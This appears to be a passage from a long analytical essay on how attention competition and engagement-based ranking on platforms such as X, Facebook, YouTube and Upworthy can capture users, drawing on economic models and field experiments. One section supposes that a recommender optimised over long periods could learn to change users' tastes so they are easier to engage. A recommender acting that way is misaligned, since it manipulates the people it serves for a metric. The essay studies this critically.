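Users aren't necessarily better off, because they have to pay. With 0.5 units of attention and two platforms, each would charge about 0.049 and the user would be left with 0.095, compared with 0.112 from the free and slightly addictive versions. The free versions leave her with more because, when platforms are addictive, the time she saves by dropping one is worth more to her on the other, so each has to offer her a better deal to keep her. A monopolist that charges takes the whole benefit. The model also leaves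 out subscription renewals. As Yudkowsky pointed out about games, a company that collects a monthly fee still gains if its customers find it hard to stop.

Limits on use could reduce addictiveness. If the user in the table's last row could give no more than 0.69 units of attention in total, the monopolist would lower its addictiveness from 0.31 to zero, and her payoff would rise from zero to 0.153. With two platforms, addictiveness would fall only to 0.09 and her payoff would be 0.107, because the platforms would still compete for the attention she was allowed to give. A suitable limit on each platform separately would remove that incentive too.

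In the model, nobody would set such a limit alone, since one person's restraint doesn't change what a platform offers to millions of others. Most participants in the phone experiment did set limits, but to control themselves. Governments have sometimes imposed limits on whole groups. Ichihashi and Kim mention a 2003 law in Thailand that banned young people from playing online games between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. China's 2007 "fatigue" system targeted the games' design by requiring developers to reduce or stop rewards after a certain number of hours of play.

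### Monopolists and antitrust

Competition isn't the whole problem, because a monopolist can also have reason to make its product addictive. In the table's second row, the monopolist's product is almost twice as addictive as either of two competitors' products. So a dominant firm has a weak excuse if it says the market left it no choice, unless other apps really are competing for its users' time.

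Some critics blame Facebook's dominance for its addictive content. Fiona Scott Morton and David Dinielli, whom Ichihashi and Kim quote, describe "addictive and exploitative content" as a reduction in quality that Facebook's market power allows. On this view, a monopolist can make its service worse, much as it can raise its price, because users have nowhere else to go. Ichihashi and Kim also cite work by James Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Samuel Weinstein on addictive technology and antitrust enforcement, among other warnings that companies may profit from features that raise engagement but harm users.

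Addiction complicates antitrust because authorities often treat higher output as a sign that a market is serving its customers. An extra hour of viewing may not be such a sign if the viewer would have paid to prevent it. Breaking up a dominant platform is also risky. It would give users alternatives, but the new companies could end up competing for the same hours of users' time. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that one platform might buy another to take account of how each service's design draws attention from the other. Few antitrust authorities would welcome that as a reason for a merger, but it follows from the model when attention is scarce.

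### Do platforms compete for the same minutes?

Whether competition does harm therefore depends largely on where a platform's extra minutes come from. In the experiment, people who were paid to leave Facebook or Instagram spent most or all of the time they saved on other phone apps. This looks like the case of scarce attention, in which a fairly fixed amount of phone time moves between apps and competition does harm. But these people had given up a whole platform for weeks. A company deciding whether to add autoplay is considering a smaller change, such as ten more minutes of use, and those minutes may not come mainly from other apps.

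The experiment with app limits gives some reason to think that the total time people spend on apps can grow. Participants who could set limits cut their combined use of the apps in the study, so temptation had been increasing total time on those apps as well as moving time between them. Some of the time they saved may have gone to games and other apps that the study didn't cover. Neither experiment varied how many rivals a platform had, which a direct test of competition would have to do.

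The answer may also change over the course of a day. Someone with half an hour for lunch has little time to spare, so a feed can get more of it only by taking it from another app. At one in the morning, the feed can take time from her sleep instead, and the firm that runs it would benefit from that even if it had no competitors.

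## How ranking by engagement can favour superstimuli

Software, not an employee, chooses the post that keeps someone scrolling at one in the morning. It selects that post from thousands of others by following rules that people wrote. X, formerly Twitter, made many of its rules public in August 2026, when it published the code that ranks its default feed, including the weights it gives different signals, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

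### How a feed picks its posts

Most of the details below come from a blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer used AI to go through the code, so some may be wrong. The software runs the first four steps each time a user loads a fresh feed, and the last two affect what she sees later.

1. *Gather candidates.* It collects a few thousand posts, some from accounts she follows and some from strangers.
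2. *Predict.* For each post, a model estimates about sixty things, such as how likely she is to like it, reply to it or report it, and how many seconds she will look at it.
3. *Weight and add.* The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
4. *Show the top posts.* After some adjustments, it keeps the best 50 and shows about 35 of them.
5. *Log behaviour.* It records what she does with them.
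6. *Retrain.* The model learns from such records, so its later predictions reflect how people responded to earlier posts.

X's own description of the system also calls the final score a weighted combination of predicted engagement. In symbols,

score = Σ *w*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ is the prediction for action *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight.

A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) gives the same ratio. For reports, the formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is usually so small that it would hardly matter without a large weight. The formula doesn't count the reports a post has received, so some people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes.

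Suppose the software is comparing an angry argument with a clear explainer. This table uses invented predictions and includes only five of the about sixty terms.

| Prediction | Weight | Argument | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 15% |
| Reply | 5 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 25 | 15 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| **Score** | | **0.318** | **0.233** |

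The argument ranks above the explainer because of its replies. Someone at X could reverse that order without having seen either post, by cutting the weight on replies from 5 to 1. The argument would then score 0.158 and the explainer 0.217.

### What people decide and what nobody decides

People at X decide which actions count, how much each one counts, and how scores are then adjusted. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a stranger's post keeps 75%. On original posts between people who follow each other, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20. An earlier version of the formula, listed by Social Media Today, gave a reply 13.5, and 75 if the tweet's author then engaged with it. Twitter changed the weights so often that it stored them separately from the rest of the code, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment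 Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

The model learns its predictions from how people have responded to earlier posts. If people often reply to posts with a mocking tone, it will learn to predict more replies to such posts, even if nobody has programmed it to recognise mockery. Because engineers chose to reward replies, the ranking will then favour mocking posts.

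A ranking formula can favour superstimuli because anything that makes a response more likely raises a post's score, whether it does so by being useful or by exaggerating a cue. Predicted reports, mutes and presses of "not interested" lower the score, so there is a check of the kind that premise 5 rules out. But it works only when people object to a post, and someone can lose an hour to posts she never thinks of reporting.

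In 2023 Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula didn't seem to count how long people paused on a tweet, because he thought rewarding pauses would promote trashy content that people can't help staring at. The 2026 formula does count viewing time, but only slightly: 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like that is certain to happen. Replies seem a bigger worry, and Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that the feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

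### A well-meaning platform

A firm might reward engagement because it believes that people use what they like. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this can go wrong by comparing the platform to a party host who kindly refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping he would take it away.

Their user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. She looks at one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

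- *v̄* is the average value of an item to her reflective side while she still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what she could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive side, which then carries her to the next item before she can consider stopping. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

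A session has two phases. Until her reflective side has had enough, she sees 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v̄* − *W* from each. After that, she keeps going only for as long as her impulsive side does, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses *W* on each. Her expected session length *T* and user value *S* are therefore

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

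*S* = (*v̄* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

She knows roughly what a visit is worth to her, and she doesn't open the app if *S* is negative. With *W* = 1, *v̄* = 3 and *q* = 0.5, raising *p* has the following effect.

| Moreishness, *p* | Items per session, *T* | User value, *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, engagement rises by 150% and user value falls by 75%. At *p* = 0.75, she doesn't want three of the five items. If a platform A/B tested each row against the one before it, engagement would rise with every change until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if a platform can vary only *p*, the setting that maximises engagement always gives her zero user value.

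The platform can't detect the problem from session lengths alone. If it leaves *p* at zero and raises *q* to 0.8, perhaps by finding items on more of the subjects she cares about, she also sees five items on average, but her user value is 10 instead of 1.

### Where engagement and value part

More moreish content is sometimes also better. Suppose that *v̄* = 3 + 2*p* and everything else stays the same. As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, user value rises from 4 to 5 and sessions lengthen from two items to three. Beyond that, value falls while sessions keep getting longer, until at *p* ≈ 0.88 the user sees about 9.5 items and gains nothing. Under Premise 4, exaggeration becomes the easier way to raise the response "beyond some point", and in this example value starts to fall at *p* = 0.5. A firm that saw users getting happier in its early tests might reasonably but wrongly expect this to continue.

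Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may keep the user interested for longer while giving her less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. That kind of padding can increase engagement without any exaggerated cue. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, choosing by engagement comes close to choosing by value.

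The user in this model can become captured even though the platform cares only about her welfare, which supports the claim that selection can produce capture without anyone intending it. The model gives weaker support to the claim that selection can produce superstimuli, because *p* can rise without any item becoming more exaggerated. Autoplay, for example, raises *p* by removing the moment when she would have decided whether to stop.

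The platform can also test whether engagement reflects what users want. It could ask users how long they had meant to stay, or whether they feel happier after longer sessions. It could switch on autoplay and see whether viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to learn when to trust engagement, rather than to rank every item. A platform that never checks is neglecting to find out whether it captures users, even though it isn't trying to.

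The user can decide to stay away when *p* is too high only if she knows how her visits go. If *p* were 0.9 and she thought it was 0.75, she would keep opening the app and lose an average of 5 per visit. People in the phone experiment underestimated their use only slightly, so most errors may be smaller than this.

### Temptation from other apps

Session length isn't the only thing that can go wrong, because a tempting item can also displace a better one. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an *enrichment*, which is what the user gets from it, and a *temptation*, which is its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest

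λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation,

where λ is between 0 and 1. The figures below are invented, with λ = 0.4.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Prank clip | 3 | 7 | 5.4 |
| Rival app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Revising for an exam | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

If the platform offers both videos, she picks the clip and gets 3. Offering only the documentary works if she has nothing more attractive to do, but if the rival app is open on her phone, she goes there and gets 1. The platform would then serve her better by offering the clip. If she is supposed to be revising, it would do best to offer nothing, because she would stop revising to watch even the documentary.

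One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

The example with the rival app shows that competition may give even a platform that cares only about its users a reason to show them tempting things, because other apps are tempting them too. Whether this is a good choice depends partly on how bad the other apps are for users.

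Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform's best strategy is to recommend whatever gives the user the most expected enrichment, allowing for what she is likely to choose. The proof assumes that the platform knows almost everything about her, including how enriching and tempting her alternatives are. In practice, the platform would have to estimate this from her choices and ratings, assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. The method beat recommenders that ignore temptation, but only in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. It also suits YouTube and Netflix better than X, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

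### A poor feed without any temptation

A feed can serve people badly even if they always choose what is best for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers two items on each visit. The user takes whichever she values more, or neither. Everyone finds popular items fairly good. Niche items are slightly bad for most people and wonderful for a few. The platform counts how often users take something, but it can't measure how much they value it.

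In the model, if a popular item is worth 1 on average and one user in 1,000 loves niche items, a niche item is worth 999 to that user and −1 to everyone else. A user who sees two popular items takes one about 84% of the time. If the platform showed the fan a niche item, she would take it almost every time. Her engagement would rise by less than a fifth, while the value she got from it would rise several hundredfold. But to find her, the platform has to show niche items to 999 people who don't want them. If fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items.

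A platform could learn what each user prefers while losing very little engagement. Besbes and colleagues compare the engagement-maximising policy with one that starts by showing one item of each kind and then adapts to what the user picks. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that the platform values each visit at 99% of the one before, the second policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises user value by 53.4%.

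That 53.4% is an average, and nearly all of it goes to a tiny group whose enjoyment the model assumes to be enormous. Besbes and colleagues also ran numerical tests with less extreme differences in taste, and again found a large loss of value for a very small gain in engagement. In both cases the model's feed is bland and contains no superstimulus, so someone who finds a feed disappointing can't conclude that it is exploiting her impulses.

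### Could a feed change its users?

In all three models, the user's tastes stay the same while the platform learns what she responds to. In their work on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues raised the stronger claim that a recommender system might change people in ways that make them easier to engage.

Whether a ranking system has an incentive to change a user's tastes depends on the period over which it is scored. Suppose a user watches five football videos a day if a feed offers her football. If it offers political arguments instead, she watches four a day in the first week and seven a day after that, as she gets drawn in. She watches more videos with football over the first week (35 against 28), but more with political arguments over four weeks (175 against 140). Software scored on each day's viewing would choose football, while software scored on the month could learn to choose the arguments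 if it tried them for long enough, even without any concept of her tastes.

The same figures would fit someone who takes a week to get into jazz and is delighted that she did. A change in taste isn't necessarily harmful, which makes capture harder to define. The phone experiment could ask people in advance how much they wanted to use their apps. But when tastes change, a woman who wanted football and now follows politics for two hours a night might give different answers before and after the change, and it isn't obvious which answer to believe.

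X's published formula is closer to the daily score, since most of its terms predict what a viewer will do with the post in front of her. But people choose its weights. If they compared sets of weights by how much viewers used X over several months, they might end up with weights that change viewers' tastes, even though the ranking model predicts only responses to the next post and nobody planned the change.

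The models and simulations above can't show whether this happens on a live platform. Kleinberg and colleagues treat users as static and suggest adding habit formation in future work. Besbes and colleagues also give users fixed tastes. A randomised comparison of recommenders with and without the incentive could detect the effect in real people, if both groups then chose from the same selection of videos. Viewing histories wouldn't be enough, because a narrowing history might mean that the feed has changed the user's tastes or just that it has become better at finding what she already liked.

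### Does wanting users back protect them?

Firms also want people to come back next year, and people may leave a feed they regret using. If a platform optimised for long-term retention instead of tonight's viewing, its interests might match those of its users.

Sometimes they do. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a user whose interest runs down as she uses a platform and recovers while she rests. Good recommendations bring her back sooner, but they also use up her interest faster. Her long-run rate of return visits works out as

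(γ/δ) × (1/*k*) × (1 − α/(β*k*)),

where *k* is the share of visits on which the platform recommends something instead of suggesting a break. Her habit of returning fades at rate α, and recommendations strengthen it at rate β. Her interest recovers at rate γ, and use depletes it at rate δ.

If β is four times α, a platform that never suggests a break gets a return rate of 0.75 × γ/δ. If it suggests one on half of her visits, the rate rises to γ/δ, a third higher. Breaks increase the rate only if β is more than twice α, so they help the platforms whose recommendations are most compelling.

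However, she also sees a third fewer recommendations, because she comes back a third more often but gets one on only half of her visits. The breaks would therefore look good to a firm that judged itself by return visits, but would lose money for one that earned it from each item she watched. "Long-term engagement" can mean either return visits or items watched. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated behaviour based on two real datasets, and measured engagement, not user value.

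Retention protects users less well in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The platform stops raising *p* just before the user quits, when her visits are worth no more to her than what she would otherwise be doing. She gets more protection if some other users are quicker to leave. Suppose some users have better things to do, so that *W* is 1.5 for them instead of 1. In the numerical case above, they quit once *p* passes two thirds. If the platform stops there, everyone sees four items per session, and the users with *W* = 1 get a value of 2. If it goes on to *p* = 0.8, the busier users quit, but the others see six items each. Total viewing is then higher if the busier users make up less than a third of all users. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest counting active users as well as measuring session length, since longer sessions with fewer users are a bad sign.

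In the model by Besbes and colleagues, even a platform that plans far ahead has an incentive to ignore niche tastes. With a discount factor of 0.999, ignoring them raises engagement by only 0.011%, a difference few A/B tests could detect. A platform that cared even slightly about value to users could therefore serve niche tastes with little loss of engagement. The model may also understate the platform's reasons to serve them, because it assumes that disappointed users never leave for good. Besbes and colleagues cite other research in which more varied recommendations improved retention.

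The objection therefore works best when dissatisfied people can leave easily, leave soon enough for the firm to connect their departure with what it changed, and are numerous enough to matter. It fails for captured users who keep coming back, who would look like satisfied customers in retention data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest detecting them by checking whether more people switch on break reminders as the platform optimises for engagement.

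## Field evidence on rankings, users and creators

Outside researchers can change what people see or ask them about particular posts, so they don't have to rely on retention data. They have mostly measured whether a ranking increases engagement or shows people more divisive content. Neither is the same as capture, because people may be glad they spent the extra time, and some enjoy divisive content.

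Ranking software selects posts, but so do users, who choose whom to follow and what to open, and creators, who choose what to make more of. A feed full of angry posts could be caused by any of the three.

### Does ranking make a feed angrier?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, took account of which accounts people had chosen to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how much higher the engagement-based feed scored, in standard deviations.

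| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Ranking therefore showed people more anger and hostility than they got from the accounts they had chosen.

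The last row gives more evidence about user value. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but among political tweets they preferred the newest ones. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. In politics, at least, the software seems to have selected tweets by something other than what people say they want. This doesn't establish capture, because the internal experiments measured time on the whole platform, and Milli and colleagues didn't ask whether participants would choose to spend less time there.

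Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The result was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may deliberately want some divisive content, so the amount in a feed is a poor measure of capture.

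### Replying in order to argue

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 715 American X users, recruited in September and October 2024, with the values expressed in their feeds. They used a language model to label the values in posts, such as caring or tradition, and correlated each person's ranking of these values with the ranking in the posts. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts the person followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts. People had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts that matched them less.

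Replies may explain this, because X's formula gives a reply far more weight than a like, and people often reply to disagree. Likes and reposts correlated with people's own values at between 0.22 and 0.41, while replies correlated at 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. If the software counts an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts that anger her, though neither she nor the engineers wanted that.

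The evidence for this explanation is thin. The analysis of individual behaviour used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only 6.8% of such events were replies, which suggests the analysis included about 65. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In their replication, the match between people's own values and the promoted values was slightly positive for Republicans but still negative for Democrats.

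People's values also aren't the same as their tastes in reading. Someone who values caring may want to read about cruelty so she can oppose it. The values the algorithm promoted most included tradition and following rules, which wouldn't obviously help create a superstimulus.

### Switching the ranking off and on

Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some users a feed with the newest posts first and left others on the usual ranking for about three months around the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

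People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) also reports that they saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change. The usual ranking therefore increased engagement and promoted incivility on Facebook, but it also limited untrustworthy posts.

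A chronological feed is also an odd baseline. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that the result depends on which posts are eligible, and that a feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently. Showing the newest posts first also rewards whoever posts most often, so chronological order is itself a way of selecting posts.

A later experiment on X suggests another reason why turning off a ranking may have little effect. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid people to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of the 4,965 Americans who completed the study had been using the chronological feed before it began.

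Switching these people to the algorithmic feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for the other users had no such effect on their views. Neither change affected wellbeing or hostility between the parties.

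Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to whom people followed. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and they keep following those accounts if they switch it off. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who weren't moved. But people who had originally picked the chronological feed may also differ from everyone else in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

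This is some of the best evidence that a feed can change its users, at least in what they follow and think. It also makes it harder to separate the algorithm from users' choices, since some of those choices began as recommendations. But the study didn't find that changes in taste made people easier to engage, and it doesn't show who or what caused the political slant. X's owner may have had his own preferences, though an earlier study found that Twitter's 2016 algorithm already favoured right-wing content under different owners.

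Most of these studies compare two feeds without following what happens as a ranking learns from its users. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which rankings kept updating in response to participants' choices. Rankings that both rewarded engagement and personalised results produced more polarised audiences and more consumption of extreme content than a neutral ranking did. Because the experiments tested the two features together, they don't show how much rewarding engagement contributed by itself.

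Engagement may not require divisiveness. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people and reports that changing the ranking can reduce polarisation without lowering engagement.

### Random videos for two million people

Changing the ranking might achieve little if people want hateful or extreme content. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested this on TipTop, her name for an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a month, about 2 million randomly chosen users received random posts, while 6 million kept the personalised feed, which ranks posts to maximise time spent on the platform. She counted a post as toxic if it was political and verbally attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority.

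| Outcome | Change with random posts |
|---|---|
| Time on the platform | −35% |
| All posts viewed | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post after viewing it | +18% |

About half of the fall in toxic viewing came from people viewing fewer posts of any kind. The personalised feed also hadn't increased everyone's exposure to toxic posts. Among people who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment, random posts cut the number they saw by 49%, from 38 a month. Those who had seen the fewest went from 10 a month to 13.

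Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes explain most of their behavior. People who received fewer toxic posts shared a larger proportion of those they saw, and a survey found no change in political attitudes. In her model, reducing exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces sharing by only 0.16%. The heaviest viewers of toxic posts cut their use of the platform the most, and reported spending more time on other platforms.

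This is strong evidence that a feed can't quickly give anyone a taste for hatred. But the selection argument doesn't require feeds to do that, because selection works on responses that already exist, as it did with the cuckoo's call. If some users enjoy hateful posts and the software finds more for them, their taste and the ranking both explain what they see.

They can also reply that Kalra measured people's tastes after they had used the personalised feed, and that a month may be too short for those tastes to fade. Only 1% of users received random posts, so creators had no reason to change what they made, and the random feed drew on posts made for an audience that the algorithm was still choosing.

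The 35% fall in time shows that personalisation is very good at holding attention, but it is little evidence of capture, because a library that handed out books at random would lose readers too. To show capture, a researcher would need something like the app limits in the phone experiment.

### Bots on YouTube

The same dispute over demand arose about YouTube. Critics accused it of leading people step by step towards extreme videos, but viewers might have found those videos without recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) built automated accounts to separate the two explanations in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

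They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube's software would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the user's history. Of the other three, one picked the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked a random suggestion from the sidebar, and one picked a random suggestion from the homepage.

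On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The gap was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

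Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between a user and his bots to the user's preferences. That suits their question, but it counts every choice as a preference. A real user may pick the most tempting suggestion on the screen, like the impulsive side of the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The bots choose by a fixed rule, so temptation doesn't affect them. The comparison therefore can't show whether a user would, on reflection, endorse what he clicked.

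The study is good evidence that following YouTube's recommendations didn't make people's viewing more partisan in the period it covers. But the most gripping videos on YouTube may not be political, and bots can't show whether people stay up too late watching them. The results also apply only to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. If that change made its recommendations more moderate, people at YouTube altered what the selection produced.

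### Headlines that win

Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait, used readers' clicks to choose its headlines. It often asked its editors for 25 headlines for a story, and they tested the most promising, usually about four. According to Nieman Lab, the site showed each of these to a small share of visitors and then switched to the one that drew the most clicks.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 205 million views. Every headline in a test advertised the same story, so the study could compare wordings while holding the story constant. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

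These are relative changes to a very low rate. People who saw an average headline clicked on it 1.39% of the time, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 views.

Matias, Munger and colleagues, in *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, found that 22% of the tests in the archive may not have assigned headlines randomly. Seven teams that had published causal research based on the archive repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of their findings materially changed, according to the Upworthy Research Archive (2024).

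Negative words may also add to the effect of other cues. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied 43,932 Upworthy headlines and found that negativity and references to group identity had additive effects, as separate cues did for Tinbergen's butterflies.

The editors clearly wanted clicks, but there is little sign that they aimed for negativity. They used slightly more positive words than negative ones, though negative words drew more clicks. Robertson and colleagues also found that later stories drew fewer clicks, so a style that won tests didn't necessarily keep working. They suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new. Facebook also changed its policies in response to clickbait, which may explain some of the decline.

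### How small advantages add up

Robertson and colleagues show which headlines got the most clicks, but not that headlines became more negative as a result. For that to happen, editors would have to copy the most-clicked headlines.

Suppose a site's editors always test four headlines and then write the next four in the style of the winner. Robertson and colleagues' figures imply that the number of negative words per headline has a standard deviation of about 0.65, and that a headline one standard deviation more negative gets 1.5% more clicks. Suppose also that everything else about a headline makes clicks vary with a standard deviation of 20%. The correlation between negativity and clicks is then only about 0.015/0.20 = 0.075.

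The best of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore has about

1.03 × 0.075 × 0.65 ≈ 0.05

more negative words than the average headline in its test. No editor would notice a twentieth of a word. But after 100 rounds of copying, it would add up to five extra negative words in a headline of about 15.

These editors would be like Darwin's dog owner. The calculation assumes that negative words never lose their effect and that editors keep varying their headlines as much as before. Real editors also have to describe the story. And if they notice that negative headlines attract more readers, they can start writing them deliberately, which makes the change a design choice.

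Newspaper editors noticed long ago that negative news sells. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that this commercial preference is older than social media, and that broadcasters have long led with crime and violence to hold viewers. Ranking software can't have created the preference, though it may speed up the copying of successful stories by quickly showing every creator what worked.

### Creators who learn from likes

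On social media, millions of users are also creators. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* argues that they want attention and status, so they repeat whatever algorithms reward. The algorithms then adapt to the new behaviour, and engineers have little control over where this leads. For example, someone who posts a mild joke and a furious complaint, and gets replies only to the complaint, may complain again without planning to.

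Some evidence supports part of this loop. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports that Brady and colleagues found each word combining moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. Replications of this kind of finding have had mixed results, and correlations between wording and sharing may partly reflect who follows whom. These correlations also don't show that the people who wrote successful posts became angrier afterwards.

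### Clickbait that comes with quality

Creators can also compete by making better things. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can invest in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. When every creator is doing as well as possible given what the others do, content with more tricks also tends to have higher quality. The paper reports the same correlation in Twitter data.

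Users can still end up worse off. The simplified example below uses invented numbers. Quality and tricks both increase engagement, but tricks annoy the viewer. Her user value is quality minus tricks, and she won't watch anything with negative user value.

| Video | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Polished | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Lavish | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

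Without its high quality, the lavish video's tricks would drive the viewer away. Ranking by engagement would show her that video, from which she would gain nothing, while a random choice would give her 0.5 on average. Immorlica and colleagues also find that ranking by engagement can serve users worse than random recommendations.

The example also explains why, in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, the average quality of what people watch can fall when tricks become harder for creators to use. Creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them.

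In the model, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality once creators have adjusted to the ranking. A platform could therefore harm both its users and itself by rewarding engagement. A short A/B test probably wouldn't detect this, because creators respond to what the whole platform rewards, and a test on 1% of users hardly changes that.

### Platforms with simulated users

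An experiment on a whole platform, including its creators, would be difficult to run on real people, so some researchers simulate platforms with language models. Larooij and Törnberg did this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) and found that familiar problems of social media appeared even without ranking by engagement. If real people behave the same way, switching off such ranking would leave some of these problems in place. That would be evidence against blaming the ranking software, but not against blaming selection more generally, because people also select posts when they decide what to repost and whom to follow.

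Simulated users may not be independent evidence about human nature, though. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of social media, so they may reproduce habits that people picked up on ranked feeds.

Researchers can check some of the behaviour of simulated users against that of real people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) created 13,835 simulated users, showed them real posts from X over 20 rounds, and tested three ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Moving news up the feed worked best. The researchers checked another method, adding news posts, against a study of human subjects and found an effect in the same direction.

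That comparison covered one of the three methods and measured engagement with news. It doesn't show that simulated users can stand in for people in a study of capture. Simulated users can like, comment and repost, but they can't lose sleep or neglect other plans.

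## Chatbots trained on what users reward

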